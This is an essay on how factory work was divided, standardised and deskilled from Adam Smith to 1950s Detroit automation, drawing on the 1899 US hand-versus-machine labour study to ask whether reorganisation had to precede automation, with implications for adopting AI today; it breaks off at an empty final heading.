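# How factory work was reorganised before it was automated, and what that implies for automating tasks today

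## The question and the terms

In manufacturing, automation means that machines carry out a task, and the handling and control around it, without a person's continuous attention. It spread through American car-engine plants in the 1940s and 1950s. By then employers had spent well over a century changing how people did factory work. They had split trades into small tasks, standardised parts and how they were made, and moved many decisions from the shop floor to an office.

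The history of factory work does not fully fit the rule that someone has to simplify a task and write it down before a machine can do it. How well it fits depends partly on what counts as automation. Such a rule would matter to any firm now deciding how to bring AI into its work. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, complain that debates about AI and jobs often invoke earlier waves of technology but seldom look at them closely.

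### A machine shop around 1880

The owner of a metalworking shop in about 1880 had plenty of machinery but little say in how the men used it. When an order came in, a machinist took a rough drawing, or made one himself, and worked out the sequence of operations. He set up the machine, found and ground his own cutting tools, and chose the speed (how fast the work or the tool turns) and the feed (how fast the tool advances into the metal). *Between Craft and Class* (Haydu 1991), a study of skilled metalworkers in the United States and Britain, describes men who walked freely between machine, grindstone and tool room, and who improvised when the shop did not have the right tool. To assemble the finished parts, workers judged the fit by eye and adjusted it with a file.

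Craftsmen also controlled who learned the trade. An apprentice served four years and might spend the first six months sweeping the floor. He learned mostly from the journeymen, the fully trained men. Custom and union rules usually limited apprentices to one for every four or five journeymen. The unions also kept labourers off the machines where they could.

Owners dealt with all this through intermediaries. In many factories a foreman hired and fired the men and drove them to work harder. In others an inside contractor took on a job from the owner, hired a crew, set their wages and decided the methods. The foreman's power over skilled men was limited. Haydu notes that a craftsman would not take instruction on how to do his work, and that a bullying foreman lost his best people. Unskilled labourers were easier to replace and presumably had less protection.

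The best-known witness to this arrangement is Frederick Taylor, the engineer who later developed a system of management to end it. He joined the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company as a labourer in 1878 and was soon running a lathe. Taylor (1911) wrote in *The Principles of Scientific Management* that the shop "was really run by the workmen, and not by the bosses." The men had agreed on a pace for each machine, about a third of what he considered a good day's work, and they drove out newcomers who exceeded it. The company already paid by the piece, but this did not help, because the men had seen the price per piece fall whenever they worked faster and so had good reason to hide how fast they could go.

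Taylor thought this concealment was only part of the reason managers knew so little about the work. A works with 500 to 1,000 men might contain twenty or thirty trades, and in each trade the men had picked up their methods by word of mouth or by watching. There might be fifty or a hundred ways of doing each element of the work, and practically nobody had written any of them down. The foremen had come up through the trades, and they knew that their own knowledge fell far short of the men's combined knowledge.

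Taylor was promoting a solution, so he had an interest in making the problem look bad, and the "third of a good day's work" is his own estimate. Haydu is much more sympathetic to the craftsmen, but his account agrees with Taylor's on who made the decisions. Taylor attributed the slow pace to deliberate restriction, while Haydu thinks it also reflected the men's own standard of a job well done.

By the mid-1950s, a line at Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit could fully machine an engine-block casting without anyone lifting it into place along the way. Reuters' *Another Industrial Revolution Predicted By American Labour*, a dispatch of March 1956, reported an output of 5,500 blocks a day with "only a handful of men". Coloured lamps warned technicians when a drill was wearing out, and if nobody replaced it the machine shut itself off. The union leader Walter Reuther gave Congress a less dramatic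 figure in 1955, when, according to Time's *Automation*, he cited an engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once required 117. On lines like these, the design of the equipment set the sequence of cuts, which a machinist of 1880 had worked out for himself.

### One block with four holes

An example makes the terms easier to tell apart. A cast-iron block the size of a brick needs four holes so that a cover can be bolted onto it. A machinist in 1880 marks where the holes go, picks and sharpens a drill, clamps the block and drills at whatever speed he judges right. If the cover does not fit, he widens the holes slightly with a file. *Worker autonomy* is his power to decide how, in what order and how fast to do this work.

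*Division of labour* means splitting the work of making the block into tasks for different people. One man marks out the holes, another drills them, and a third files off the rough edges and checks that the cover fits. Each may still work in his own way.

*Standardisation* means fixing the product, parts, tools and methods so that each repetition is the same. The owner decides that every block will have the same four holes, within the same small margin of error, and buys a jig, a steel frame that clamps over the block and guides the drill to the right spots. The machinist then no longer has to mark out the holes. *Codification* means turning know-how that the machinist carried in his head into explicit instructions, as when the owner hangs a card by the machine giving the drill size, speed and feed.

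*Mechanisation* means having a powered machine do a task while a person still feeds, guides or watches it. For example, a belt from a steam engine turns a drill that a man used to crank by hand. Machinists can keep all their autonomy through this change, and in 1880 they still had most of it.

With *automation*, the block slides into position by itself, clamps close on it, four drills advance and withdraw, and the block moves to the next station. A person comes over when a lamp lights up.

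Some machines fall between the last two. From the 1890s employers bought turret lathes and screw machines that, once set up, ran through a series of cuts unaided, though an operative still loaded and unloaded the pieces. People in the 1950s could not agree on where to draw the line either. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), which came out of the first congressional hearings on the subject, quoted one witness's short definition, "the automatic handling of parts between progressive production processes". It then offered a stricter one based on feedback, in which sensors pass information back to the machine and the machine corrects itself, for example to allow for tool wear. Our block line meets the short definition as soon as a conveyor links the stations. It would meet the stricter one only if it measured its own holes and adjusted the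 drills. According to *Automation*, an encyclopaedia article from the 1960s, the researcher James Bright gave up on a single definition in 1958 and ranked production technology on 17 levels, from bare hands to machines that anticipate a needed correction.

The dates of automation depend on how it is defined. If a screw machine counts, some automation came before nearly all of Taylor's influence. A definition that requires feedback excludes much of what Detroit called automation.

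*Deskilling* means replacing skilled workers with less skilled ones, or narrowing the skill that a job requires. With the jig and the card in place, the owner can put a cheaper, briefly trained operative on the drill, or keep the machinist and have him drill the same four holes all day. Haydu distinguishes three changes to machinists' work: knowledge passed to management, manual skill was built into machines, and the remaining work was split into specialised jobs. In the firms of the British Engineering Employers' Federation, the share of workers classed as skilled fell from 60 per cent in 1914 to 34 per cent in 1928, while the semi-skilled share rose from 20 to 53 per cent. Some of the skill moved elsewhere in the factory, since somebody had to make the jigs and set up and repair the machines.

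### Three versions of the claim

"Reorganisation" can mean dividing the work, standardising it or taking decisions away from the people who do it. Someone who says that reorganisation helped make automation possible could mean any of these three changes.

The strongest claim is that factory work had to be reorganised before any machine could take it over. A weaker claim is that reorganisation helped, and that engineers could have automated a craft job as it stood, but later or at greater expense. The third is that reorganisation and automation had the same causes. A large market makes it worthwhile to standardise a product and to buy special machines for it, and an employer who wants control over pace and wages has a motive to reorganise the work and to automate it.

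Necessity is the easiest of these claims to refute, because it would take only one factory that automated a task while craftsmen still did it in their own various ways. The claim does have a plausible mechanism behind it. A fixed set of drills will miss its marks if the blocks differ in size, and an unusually hard casting may break a drill that a machinist would have eased off. *Automation* reports that "Detroit automation", the linking of machine tools into one continuous line, needed raw material of uniform quality because a machine could not adjust to an overly hard piece of steel as readily as a person could. It adds that in most manufacturing industries automation was feasible only with precise measurement and standardised parts, and that short production runs could not justify the cost. Each part of reorganisation needs its own test, because this evidence supports standardisation as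 a precondition, at least for inflexible machines, but not the idea that managers first had to time workers with a stopwatch or take away their discretion.

If reorganisation helped automation but was not necessary for it, we would expect plants to have automated both with and without reorganising first, but the reorganised plants to have done so sooner or more cheaply. The plants compared must be similar in size and product. Otherwise, the difference may only reflect that big firms do more of both.

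If the common-cause version is right, the link should fade when we compare firms with the same sales volume and the same relations with their workers. Haydu's account leans towards this version. He attributes the changes in machinists' work to markets, new technology and workplace conflict together, and finds them furthest advanced in bicycles, cars and electrical goods, where firms sold standard products in quantity. But the other two versions are also consistent with this pattern, since a large market may encourage automation by first encouraging standardisation.

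The evidence about motives is just as hard to sort out. Hounshell (1999), in *Assets, Organizations, Strategies, and Traditions*, reconstructs the December 1949 meeting at which Ford's executives chose to build a single engine plant in Cleveland to make 4,000 to 4,500 engines a day. They wanted volume, but they had also resolved to depend less on the strike-prone Rouge plant, and they chose Cleveland even though the company's own studies showed lower unit costs in Detroit.

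Causation can also run from the machine to the job. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023), in *De-skilling*, conclude from American data of the 1890s that adopting steam and other inanimate power itself caused deskilling. Where that happened, the narrower job cannot have been a condition for the machine. The most useful evidence therefore follows single operations before and after a change. An 1899 report by the United States Commissioner of Labor comes close to this by comparing hand and machine methods. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, use it to estimate that powered machinery accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the overall gain in productivity, so other changes in the work could account for much of the rest.

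### Dates and overlaps

- 1776: Adam Smith describes the division of labour in a pin workshop.
- 1878: Taylor joins Midvale, and in 1882 he begins to put the first parts of his system into practice there.
- 1899: The Commissioner of Labor's report on hand and machine labour appears.
- 1910–1911: The lawyer Louis Brandeis makes the phrase "scientific management" famous in a railway-rates case, and Taylor publishes his book under that name.
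- 1913: Ford tries a moving line for magnetos, part of the Model T's electrical system, and six months later, on 7 October, one for whole chassis.
- 1920s and 1930s: Carmakers experiment with transfer machines, lines of linked machine tools that pass a part automatically from one cutting station to the next. These come to dominate American engine plants in the 1940s and 1950s, according to *Automation, Transfer Machinery, and Mass Production in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (2015).
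- 1947: In April Delmar Harder, Ford's head of manufacturing, sets up an Automation Department, an episode that *The Rise of The Machines, 1947* (2013) recounts.
- Late 1940s onward: Engineers develop numerical control, the steering of a machine tool by coded instructions prepared in advance.
- 1961: General Motors installs the first Unimate robot at Trenton, New Jersey, to unload a die-casting press, as The Henry Ford's *The Industrial Revolution & the Auto Industry* records.

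A list like this makes the stages look more separate than they were. Powered machinery was common before Taylor became a manager. In *Steam power, establishment size, and labor productivity growth*, Atack, Bateman and Margo (2008) found from census returns that 17 per cent of American manufacturing workers were in establishments that used steam power in 1850, and slightly more than half were by 1880. These figures include people in those establishments who still worked by hand, so they overstate how many tasks were mechanised. Schneider and Vipond point out that the machines of 1750 to 1850 had already taken over work from the hands of spinners and the arms and legs of weavers.

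Large establishments were also much more likely to use steam than small ones, which makes it harder to separate the effect of machines from the effect of size. Machines and reorganisation could come in a different order from one job to the next. At Midvale the lathes were running well before Taylor set out to reorganise the men who worked them. On Ford's first moving chassis line, reorganisation came first. The 140 assemblers stood at fixed places along 150 feet of floor, and Assembly Magazine reports that men still pushed the chassis past them by hand.

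## Dividing and standardising work, 1776 to the 1880s

Adam Smith linked the division of labour to the invention of machines in the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He used pin-making as his example because the trade was small enough for a visitor to see every step under one roof.

### The pin workshop

Smith had seen a workshop where ten men shared the eighteen or so operations of pin-making. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it and a fourth sharpened the point. Making the head took two or three more operations, and attaching it was another. In *Of the Division of Labor*, as reproduced by Econlib, Smith wrote that the ten men could make about twelve pounds of pins a day when they exerted themselves. At upwards of 4,000 pins to the pound, that is about 48,000 pins, or 4,800 per man. Smith thought a man working alone could not have made twenty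 in a day, and perhaps not even one.

The increase in output of at least 240 times in Smith's comparison combines the effect of dividing the work with the effect of training, because his lone worker has never learned the trade and does not know how to use its machinery. A trained pin-maker who did all eighteen steps himself would surely have made more than twenty pins a day, but Smith gives no figure for him.

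Adam Smith gave three reasons why dividing work raises output. First, a worker who does one thing all day gets quicker at it. A blacksmith who had never made nails could turn out 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, while boys who had only ever made nails could each make over 2,300. Second, a specialised worker saves the time it takes to change tools and settle into a new job. Third, he is more likely to think of a machine to make the task easier.

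This last reason depends on attention, because someone who spends his life on one simple operation will sooner or later look for an easier way to do it. Smith believed that common workmen had invented many of the machines used in the most finely divided trades. His best-known example is a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine as the piston rose and fell. The boy tied a string from the valve handle to another part of the engine, which then worked the valve for him, and went off to play.

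An editor's note in Econlib calls this story largely mythical. It probably derives from a 1744 account of a boy named Humphry Potter, who added a catch to the engine he attended and raised its speed from at most ten strokes a minute to fifteen or sixteen. A float already worked the valve, so Potter improved an existing mechanism rather than automating his own job. Smith gave workmen only part of the credit for improving machines. He wrote that many improvements came from professional machine-makers and from "philosophers", whose trade was to observe things and combine them.

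The mathematician Charles Babbage, who toured English workshops while trying to build a calculating engine, explained in more detail how a task becomes a machine's work. His 1832 book, *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, follows a man cutting metal on a lathe. The man finds that one angle of the tool gives the cleanest cut, so he thinks of fixing the tool at that angle. He has to move the tool slowly and in a straight line, so he thinks of using a screw. The result is the slide rest, a holder that guides the tool in place of the worker's hands.

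Once each step of a process has its own simple tool, someone can join the tools and drive them from one source of power. Babbage called the result a machine. He doubted that workmen would often be the ones to build it, because joining up a whole process took a wide knowledge of machinery and the ability to make mechanical drawings. He suspected that many early manufacturing ventures had failed because they lacked both.

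### Paying only for the skill each step needs

Babbage thought that Smith had overrated dexterity, since after three or four years a man who does several jobs is nearly as good at each as a man who has done only that job. He also thought Smith had missed the main saving, which was in wages. A worker who makes the whole article must have enough skill for the hardest step and enough strength for the heaviest, and his employer pays for both all day. By dividing the work, the employer can pay for only the skill and strength each step needs.

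Babbage worked this out for a pound of English pins, or 5,546 pins. In the table below, "d." means old pence, twelve to the shilling (s.). The last column shows what each step would cost if the best-paid worker, the man who tinned the pins, did it at his rate of 6s. for a twelve-hour day.

| Step | Worker and daily pay | Hours of labour | Actual cost | Cost at the tinner's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
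| Drawing wire | Man, 3s. 3d. | 0.36 | 1.25d. | 2.18d. |
| Straightening wire | Woman, 1s.; girl, 6d. | 0.60 | 0.43d. | 3.60d. |
| Pointing | Man, 5s. 3d. | 0.30 | 1.78d. | 1.80d. |
| Twisting and cutting heads | Boy, 4½d.; man, 5s. 4½d. | 0.08 | 0.23d. | 0.48d. |
| Fixing heads | Woman, 1s. 3d. | 4.00 | 5.00d. | 24.00d. |
| Tinning | Man, 6s.; woman, 3s. | 0.21 | 1.00d. | 1.29d. |
| Papering | Woman, 1s. 6d. | 2.13 | 3.20d. | 12.79d. |
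| Total | | 7.69 | 12.87d. | 46.14d. |

Pins made without dividing the work would cost about 3.6 times as much (Babbage says three and three quarters, slightly more than his own numbers give). Most of the difference comes from fixing the heads and sticking the finished pins into paper. These two steps took four fifths of the time, and women did them for a quarter of the tinner's pay or less.

The weak point of Babbage's calculation is that it treats wages as a measure of skill. The woman who helped with the tinning worked the same hours as the man for half the money, and she was often his wife. Fixing heads cannot have been as easy as the low pay implies, because a good worker fixed 10,000 to 15,000 a day and struck each one several times. Employers paid women and children less for reasons that had little to do with skill. Dividing the work let employers hire them, so some of the saving came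 from their lower pay rather than from the lower skill each task required.

An employer who knows what each step costs can also see where a machine would save money. On the table's figures, fixing the heads in three quarters of the time would cut the labour cost by about a tenth, whereas spinning the head wire twice as fast would save almost nothing. But dividing the work also makes labour cheaper, so a machine saves less by replacing it. A machine that fixes heads would replace a woman paid 1¼d. an hour, when without the division of work it might have replaced a craftsman paid 6d.

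Babbage then described an American machine that made pins from a coil of wire. Pincers pulled out one pin's length and a blade cut it off. A small lathe spun the piece against a steel mill to sharpen it, and a second lathe finished the point. Clamps then gripped the pin while a punch drove its blunt end into a conical hollow to form the head. The steps come in much the same order as in the workshop, and the inventor may well have learned from the divided process, but he did not copy it. He dropped the most expensive step, in which women put a tiny coil of wire on each pin and hammered it tight, and had the machine squeeze the head out of the pin's own wire.

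### Tables made like pins

Babbage's other example involved no machinery at first. During the French Revolution, the government wanted a huge set of mathematical tables to go with its new decimal system and put Gaspard de Prony in charge. De Prony saw that even with three or four able colleagues, he would not live long enough to finish. According to a story Babbage reprinted (in French in the Project Gutenberg edition), he opened a copy of Smith in front of a bookshop, found the passage on pin-making and decided to manufacture his logarithms the same way.

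He set up three groups. Five or six leading mathematicians looked for formulas that many people could calculate with at the same time. Seven or eight competent mathematicians used these formulas to calculate starting numbers, and checked the results. Sixty to eighty others filled in the tables, using only addition and subtraction. Nine tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than the people who did. The tables filled seventeen large volumes.

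The method of differences made this possible. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and these differences go up by 2 each time. To find the next square, a clerk adds 2 to 9, which gives 11, and then adds 11 to 25, which gives 36. He does not need to know what a square is. For logarithms, the differences are only nearly constant, so the clerks needed fresh starting numbers at intervals.

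This work was codified about as fully as work can be, and Babbage meant his calculating engine to replace the whole third group. By the time he revised his book, he had a working section with three columns of five figures, about a ninth of the engine he planned. He never finished the engine, and the British government gave up on the project in 1842, partly because accurate metal parts were so slow and expensive to make. So a task can be ready for a machine long before anyone can build one. Babbage also expected the mathematicians to rework their formulas again once the engine existed, so some of the reorganisation would have come after the machine.

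### Marx and Ure

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx used envelope making as his example. In the old workshop, one man folded the paper, another applied the gum, a third turned over the flap and a fourth embossed it. By the time Marx wrote, a single machine did all of this and made more than 3,000 envelopes an hour. He thought that the division of labour among hand workers generally gave the first systems of machinery their "natural basis". He had already accepted Babbage's definition of a machine as a union of simple tools in *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, where he added that the division of labour had created those tools.

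Marx thought that some machines came about differently. He regarded the power loom as a mechanical version of the tool that a single weaver had used, so it took over a craftsman's operation that nobody had divided. He also argued that in a system of machines, engineers analyse the process itself, without asking how human hands would carry it out. They could base the layout on the old division of labour, but they did not have to.

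Andrew Ure, a Glasgow professor and factory enthusiast, had already declared the pin workshop out of date in 1835. He wrote in *The Philosophy of the Manufacturers* that the principle of the factory was "to substitute mechanical science for hand skill". When a step needed unusual dexterity, the manufacturer took it away from the skilled man as soon as he could and gave it to a machine that a child could supervise. Ure considered skilled men self-willed and liable to do great damage to a mechanical system. In a passage quoted by History of Information, he admired Anthony Strutt, who ran the machine department of two large cotton factories and would not employ anyone who had served an apprenticeship. Strutt set a ploughboy to turn shafts weighing several tons.

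Ure's view is closer to Babbage's than it sounds, because he also wanted to break a process into its "essential constituents". He rejected dividing it by grades of human skill, which has one man spend years learning a single difficult step. In his factory the employer divides the process into steps that machines can perform, and moves the machine-minders between them as he likes. Someone still has to analyse the work first, but it need not ever have been divided among specialised hand workers.

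Ure also described a change that had barely begun as if it were finished. He wrote that the self-acting lathe had superseded the skilled turner, yet 45 years later machinists were still grinding their own tools and choosing their own speeds. In the American evidence from the 1890s, Atack and colleagues trace far more deskilling to the division of labour than to powered machinery.

### A flour mill and a spinning mule

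The flour mill that Oliver Evans built in Delaware in about 1785 supports Ure better than most of Ure's own examples. In older mills, water power already turned the millstones, but men carried the grain and meal. *The Genius Of Oliver Evans*, in Invention & Technology, describes how workers cleaned the grain on the top floor, ground it on the second, collected the meal on the first and hoisted it back to the third, where men called hopper boys spread it out to cool and dry.

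Evans replaced the carrying with a chain of buckets for lifting, belts and a large screw for moving grain and meal sideways, and a twelve-foot rotating rake that did the hopper boys' job. The water wheel drove the system, and the mill ran continuously, according to History of Information's *Oliver Evans Builds the First Automated Flour Mill*. American Heritage's *Industrial Revolutionary* traces the bucket elevator to a pump that the Romans knew and the screw to Archimedes or earlier, and describes only the rake, itself called the hopper boy, as entirely new. Combining the parts into one automatic process was also new.

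According to Grist from Abbott's Mill, Evans changed how grain and flour moved between steps but not how millers cleaned, ground, sifted or packed. This is exactly what the short definition of automation from the 1950s covers, and Evans did it without timing anyone or writing out a standard method. His mill is nearly a counterexample to the claim that reorganisation has to come first, but the hopper boys already had a simple, separate job. Grain is also unusually easy to handle by machine because it pours and one bucketful is much like another, so Evans did not need the standard parts that a machine for assembling muskets would require.

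Other millers adopted the system. Mills Archive's *Oliver Evans 1755 1819* reports that the Ellicott family of Baltimore had Evans refit their mills in 1789, and that another leading miller, Joseph Tatnall, estimated that the system saved him $37,000 in one year. That sum would have paid the wages of far more labourers than a mill employed, so if the figure is right, most of the gain must have come from more or better flour.

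Cotton spinning is a harder test because the machine had to replace a skill. The mule was a spinning machine with a carriage that rolled outwards to stretch and twist the threads. On older mules, the spinner pushed the carriage back by hand and guided the new yarn onto the spindles, which took strength and a fine touch. In 1825 Richard Roberts, a Manchester engineer, patented a self-acting mule that also made this return movement, and he improved it in 1830. Ure cites a factory owner near Stockport who expected the change to let him do without nearly forty male spinners, each paid about 25s. a week, and so save £50 a week.

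Roberts automated the difficult part of the spinner's job without anyone having first divided the job into easy pieces for cheaper workers. But the older mule already made each stretch of thread much like the last, so he had a regular cycle to work from. Earlier mechanisation had standardised some of the work that a manager might otherwise have had to standardise.

The owners' hopes only partly came true. Marx noted in the 1860s that fine-spinning mills still needed a worker to help bring the carriage in. In Lancashire, men mostly stayed in charge of the self-acting mules. Threads still broke, and someone had to watch the machine and direct the young assistants who rejoined the threads.

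### Parts that fit without filing

A musket has dozens of parts that must fit together closely. Craftsmen filed the parts to fit each gun, so a part from one gun would seldom fit another. According to LSE, firearms manufacturers began trying to make the parts interchangeable at the start of the nineteenth century, which would reduce the skill needed to assemble a gun and make assembly easier to automate.

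The method people came to call the "American system" starts with a model gun that the armoury keeps as its reference. Toolmakers copy its dimensions into gauges, hardened steel shapes that show whether a part is the right size. Jigs guide the cutting tools, and fixtures hold the part in the same position every time. Measuring each cut from the same point on the part helps keep small errors from adding up. The part goes through a sequence of machines, each set up for one cut, and an inspector checks it against the gauges along the way.

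The Royal Navy had something like the machine sequence by about 1808, in the block mills at Portsmouth. Blocks are the wooden pulleys in a ship's rigging, and the navy used around 100,000 a year. Marc Brunel designed a set of about 45 machines, which Henry Maudslay built. Each type did one job, such as boring a hole or shaping the outside. By the usual estimate, the machines let ten labourers do the work of 110 skilled men. This was mostly mechanisation, because men still carried the blocks from one machine to the next and clamped them in place. Brunel divided the process and designed the machines together, so neither clearly came first.

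Metal gun parts had to be made much more accurately than wooden blocks, and making them interchangeable took far longer. Eli Whitney contracted in 1798 to supply the US government with 10,000 muskets in about two years. He delivered the last of them in 1809, and the parts of surviving examples are not interchangeable. John Hall did better with a rifle he made at the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, Virginia. In the winter of 1826–27 government examiners took apart a batch of his rifles, mixed up the pieces and reassembled them. The national armouries achieved the same with ordinary muskets only in the 1840s.

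LSE attributes the delay to the need for better measuring tools and machine tools, without which interchangeable parts did not pay. The government paid much of the expense because it wanted guns that soldiers could repair with spare parts, and it could keep funding gauges and special machines through years when hand-fitted muskets were probably cheaper. For a long time, standard parts still depended partly on craft skill, because armoury workers often filed a machined part by hand until it passed the gauge.

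Private firms had less reason to be so patient about standardising parts. In 1880 Singer made about half a million sewing machines, and its fitters still filed the parts to make them fit.

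## What the 1899 study of hand and machine labour shows

Pin-making, flour milling and gun-making are well documented because people at the time found them remarkable, so they may not be typical. A much broader comparison began in 1894, when the US Congress told the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to find out how machinery affected labour and the cost of production. Congress was worried that the men who remembered the old methods were "fast passing away". Wright's staff spent five years on the study and published the results in 1899 as two volumes of tables, almost 1,600 pages in all.

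### How the agents worked

Wright's agents studied 672 products, 626 of them manufactured goods. For each product, they found one producer who used old-fashioned hand methods and one who used the most modern machinery. They started with the machine producer, using the firm's books and payrolls and interviews with managers and foremen to list every task in order, with the tools, the source of power, the workers' occupations and pay, and the time it took. They then made the same list for the hand producer and noted which of the factory's tasks, if any, covered the same work as each hand task. They scaled both lists to the same quantity of goods so that the times could be compared.

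The labels "hand" and "machine" are loose. Hand workers used saws, hammers and knitting needles, and factory workers still did many tasks with similar tools. Wright also counted the division of labour, in which each workman did only a small part of the work on an article, as part of the machine method. His agents therefore compared two whole ways of making something, and anyone who wants to measure the engines' contribution has to separate it from the other differences afterwards.

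Wright wrote in 1900 that nobody could carry the calculations through so many different processes. In the early 1970s the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman still thought the tables too complex to digitise. In *Digitizing Carroll D. Wright's "Hand and Machine Labor" Study*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) describe how they eventually digitised them.

### A hundred pairs of shoes

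Unit 71 in the tables is 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes. It is the main example in Atack, Margo and Rhode's *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2019), which mostly describes mechanisation. The hand producer was a bespoke shoemaker who made a single pair, and the machine producer was a factory that made 1,500. The shoemaker did 72 tasks and the factory did 173, of which 80 used steam power.

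The factory skipped some of the shoemaker's work. He traced each customer's feet and carved a last, the wooden form on which he built the shoe. The carving took him 54 minutes a pair, or about 90 hours for every 100 pairs. The factory saved this time by buying lasts in standard sizes from a specialist and using them for thousands of pairs. Buying them this way required a supplier with a lathe and customers who would accept a standard size, but no new machine in the shoe factory.

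Other tasks split into several. The shoemaker sorted his leather once, but the factory had eight sorting tasks, because the parts of a shoe no longer came from a single hide and workers had to match them by look and feel. A few tasks merged. The shoemaker used a round awl to fix the shank (the stiffener under the arch) and a square one to attach the outer sole, while in the factory a heavy sewing machine did both jobs in one operation. Many tasks stayed the same except for the tool. The shoemaker trimmed surplus leather with a knife, and a factory worker trimmed it by turning the shoe against a powered blade.

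The table below gives the averages for 610 manufactured products. The last column shows how many of the factory tasks in each row used steam.

| What happened to the task | Share of hand tasks | Share of factory tasks | Factory tasks using steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept one for one | 67% | 46% | 44% |
| One task split into several | 13% | 15% | 56% |
| Several tasks merged into one | 11% | 4% | 76% |
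| Several tasks rearranged into several others | 4% | 2% | 59% |
| Dropped | 4% | – | – |
| New | – | 33% | 36% |

Two thirds of the hand tasks remained single tasks, and factories used steam power for nearly half of these. So they could use a machine for an operation without first breaking it into smaller pieces, but they usually changed who performed it. The shoemaker did all 72 tasks himself, while in the typical factory each worker did one.

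Split tasks were more likely to use steam than tasks that stayed whole. This may be because simplifying a task prepares it for a machine, or because using the machine required splitting the task. Merged tasks used steam most often. In these cases, the machine's designer had ignored the old boundaries between tasks, as Marx said engineers could.

The agents may have overstated how many tasks stayed the same, because they listed the factory's tasks first and then worked backwards to the hand method. They could have split a craftsman's continuous work into the factory's units, for example by recording 72 tasks for a shoemaker who might not have divided his work that way.

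### Why a third of the factory's tasks were new

About 15 per cent of the new tasks were running the steam engines and feeding the boilers, which engineers and firemen did. About 20 per cent were supervising the workers and inspecting, finishing and packing the goods.

The shoemaker had not needed an inspector because he made the whole shoe and answered to the customer for it. No factory worker had that responsibility. Someone who cut soles all day might never see the finished shoe, so the owner had to pay an inspector to check it and a foreman to keep the work moving from one person to the next. Some of the judgement the shoemaker had exercised as he worked became separate jobs.

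These jobs could take a lot of time. Atack and colleagues describe a plant where six men made steel garden rakes in 16 operations. Cutting the iron to size took less than two and a half minutes for a dozen rakes. Inspecting the rakes and overseeing the plant took 24 minutes.

Most new tasks were shorter than this, and together they took about 16 per cent of the factories' labour time. The tasks that factories dropped had taken only 3 per cent of the hand producers' time. Dividing the work therefore took extra time for coordination, but the factories saved much more time elsewhere.

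### Where the time went

From raw material to finished product, the machine method took about a seventh of the labour time of the hand method. For operations that appear under both methods, the machine method took on average 17 per cent of the hand time.

Only 55 per cent of these matched operations used steam or water power in the factory. With the new tasks included, the figure falls to 47.5 per cent, so about half of the tasks under the "machine" method involved no engine. This unpowered work also went much faster than it had in the hand shops, although Wright had assumed it was mostly simple and unimportant.

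To estimate how much of the saving came from power, Atack and colleagues first compared powered and unpowered operations in the making of the same product. They worked with logarithms, which turn proportional savings into amounts that can be added up. The average change in the log of the time was −1.761. Using power went with an extra change of −1.037, and 55.2 per cent of operations used it, so power accounts for

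1.037 × 0.552 ÷ 1.761 = 0.325,

or about a third of the saving.

This figure is probably too high, because owners had most reason to buy a machine where they expected it to save the most time. To correct for this, the researchers needed an instrumental variable, which here means something that made the use of power more likely but had no other effect on how long an operation took. They used the verbs with which Wright's staff had described the hand work. A team member who knew the history of technology saw only the list of verbs and sorted them by whether any machine of the time could have done that kind of work. The verbs judged possible for a machine included "cutting", "sewing" and "stitching", and the rest included "overseeing", "finishing" and "marking". Operations in the first group were about 32 percentage points more likely to use power.

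Using only this part of the variation in power reduces power's estimated share of the saving to 23.5 per cent. On that estimate, the matched operations would have taken about 26 per cent of the hand time if everything except power had changed. With power as well, they took 17 per cent.

Even the lower estimate of the engines' effect may be too high. Cutting and stitching are repetitive, so workers who specialise in them may gain more speed than those who specialise in finishing or marking. If so, an estimate based on the verbs includes some of the effect of specialisation as well as the effect of power.

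The rest of the saving is harder to explain. In a broader comparison, differences in the division of labour accounted for about 16 per cent of the saving and large production runs for about 2 per cent. Nearly 10 per cent was associated with the greater age of the hand records, and about a third remained unexplained. In *The Division of Labor and Economies of Scale*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2014) had earlier attributed 45 per cent to the division of labour, but they did not track which operations used power. Neither figure for the division of labour is a causal estimate, and the difference between them shows how much the result depends on which other factors are included.

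### Who did the work

In their paper on deskilling, Atack and colleagues sorted the workers' 1,703 job titles into white-collar, skilled manual, semi-skilled and unskilled work, using categories from later censuses. In the average matched operation, skilled manual workers did 43 per cent of the work under the hand method and 12 per cent under the machine method. Nearly all of the share they lost went to semi-skilled operatives.

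Here, an operation counts as deskilled if semi-skilled and unskilled workers did a larger share of it in the factory than in the hand shop. By this definition, 35.7 per cent of operations were deskilled. In most of these, less skilled workers did all of an operation that skilled workers had previously done alone.

The researchers then used the same verbs to estimate the effect of power. Using power made an operation 10.1 percentage points more likely to be deskilled. Since 55.3 per cent of operations used power, the share of deskilling that they attribute to mechanisation is

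0.101 × 0.553 ÷ 0.357 = 0.156,

or about 16 per cent. In other words, power accounts for between five and six of the nearly 36 operations in every hundred that lost skill.

Deskilling was also common in operations that stayed unpowered. The skilled workers' share fell by 24 percentage points in these operations, compared with 36 points in the powered ones. As Babbage had pointed out, an owner could give a job to a lower-paid worker without buying a machine for it.

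To see what else mattered, the researchers measured the division of labour by the fraction of a product's operations that the average worker performed. This fell from 49 per cent under the hand method to 9 per cent under the machine method. In a separate regression, the increased division of labour accounted for about 46 per cent of the deskilling, and mechanisation for 8 per cent. The 46 per cent and the 16 per cent above come from different calculations, so they cannot be added together. The researchers had no equivalent of the verbs for the division of labour, so they do not claim that it caused the deskilling.

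Another problem with the 46 per cent is that the researchers classed a craftsman who made the whole article alone as skilled, so all 72 of the shoemaker's tasks count as skilled work, including the easy ones. A factory worker who only trimmed leather would probably count as semi-skilled. Yet Josephine Goldmark, who wrote a book on industrial fatigue in 1912, thought the trimming machine took skill and close attention, because one wrong movement could cut into the upper part of the shoe. The trimmer knew less about shoemaking than the shoemaker, but he was not necessarily worse at trimming. Part of the link between dividing labour and deskilling therefore comes from measuring skill by the breadth of a person's trade.

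### Which change came first

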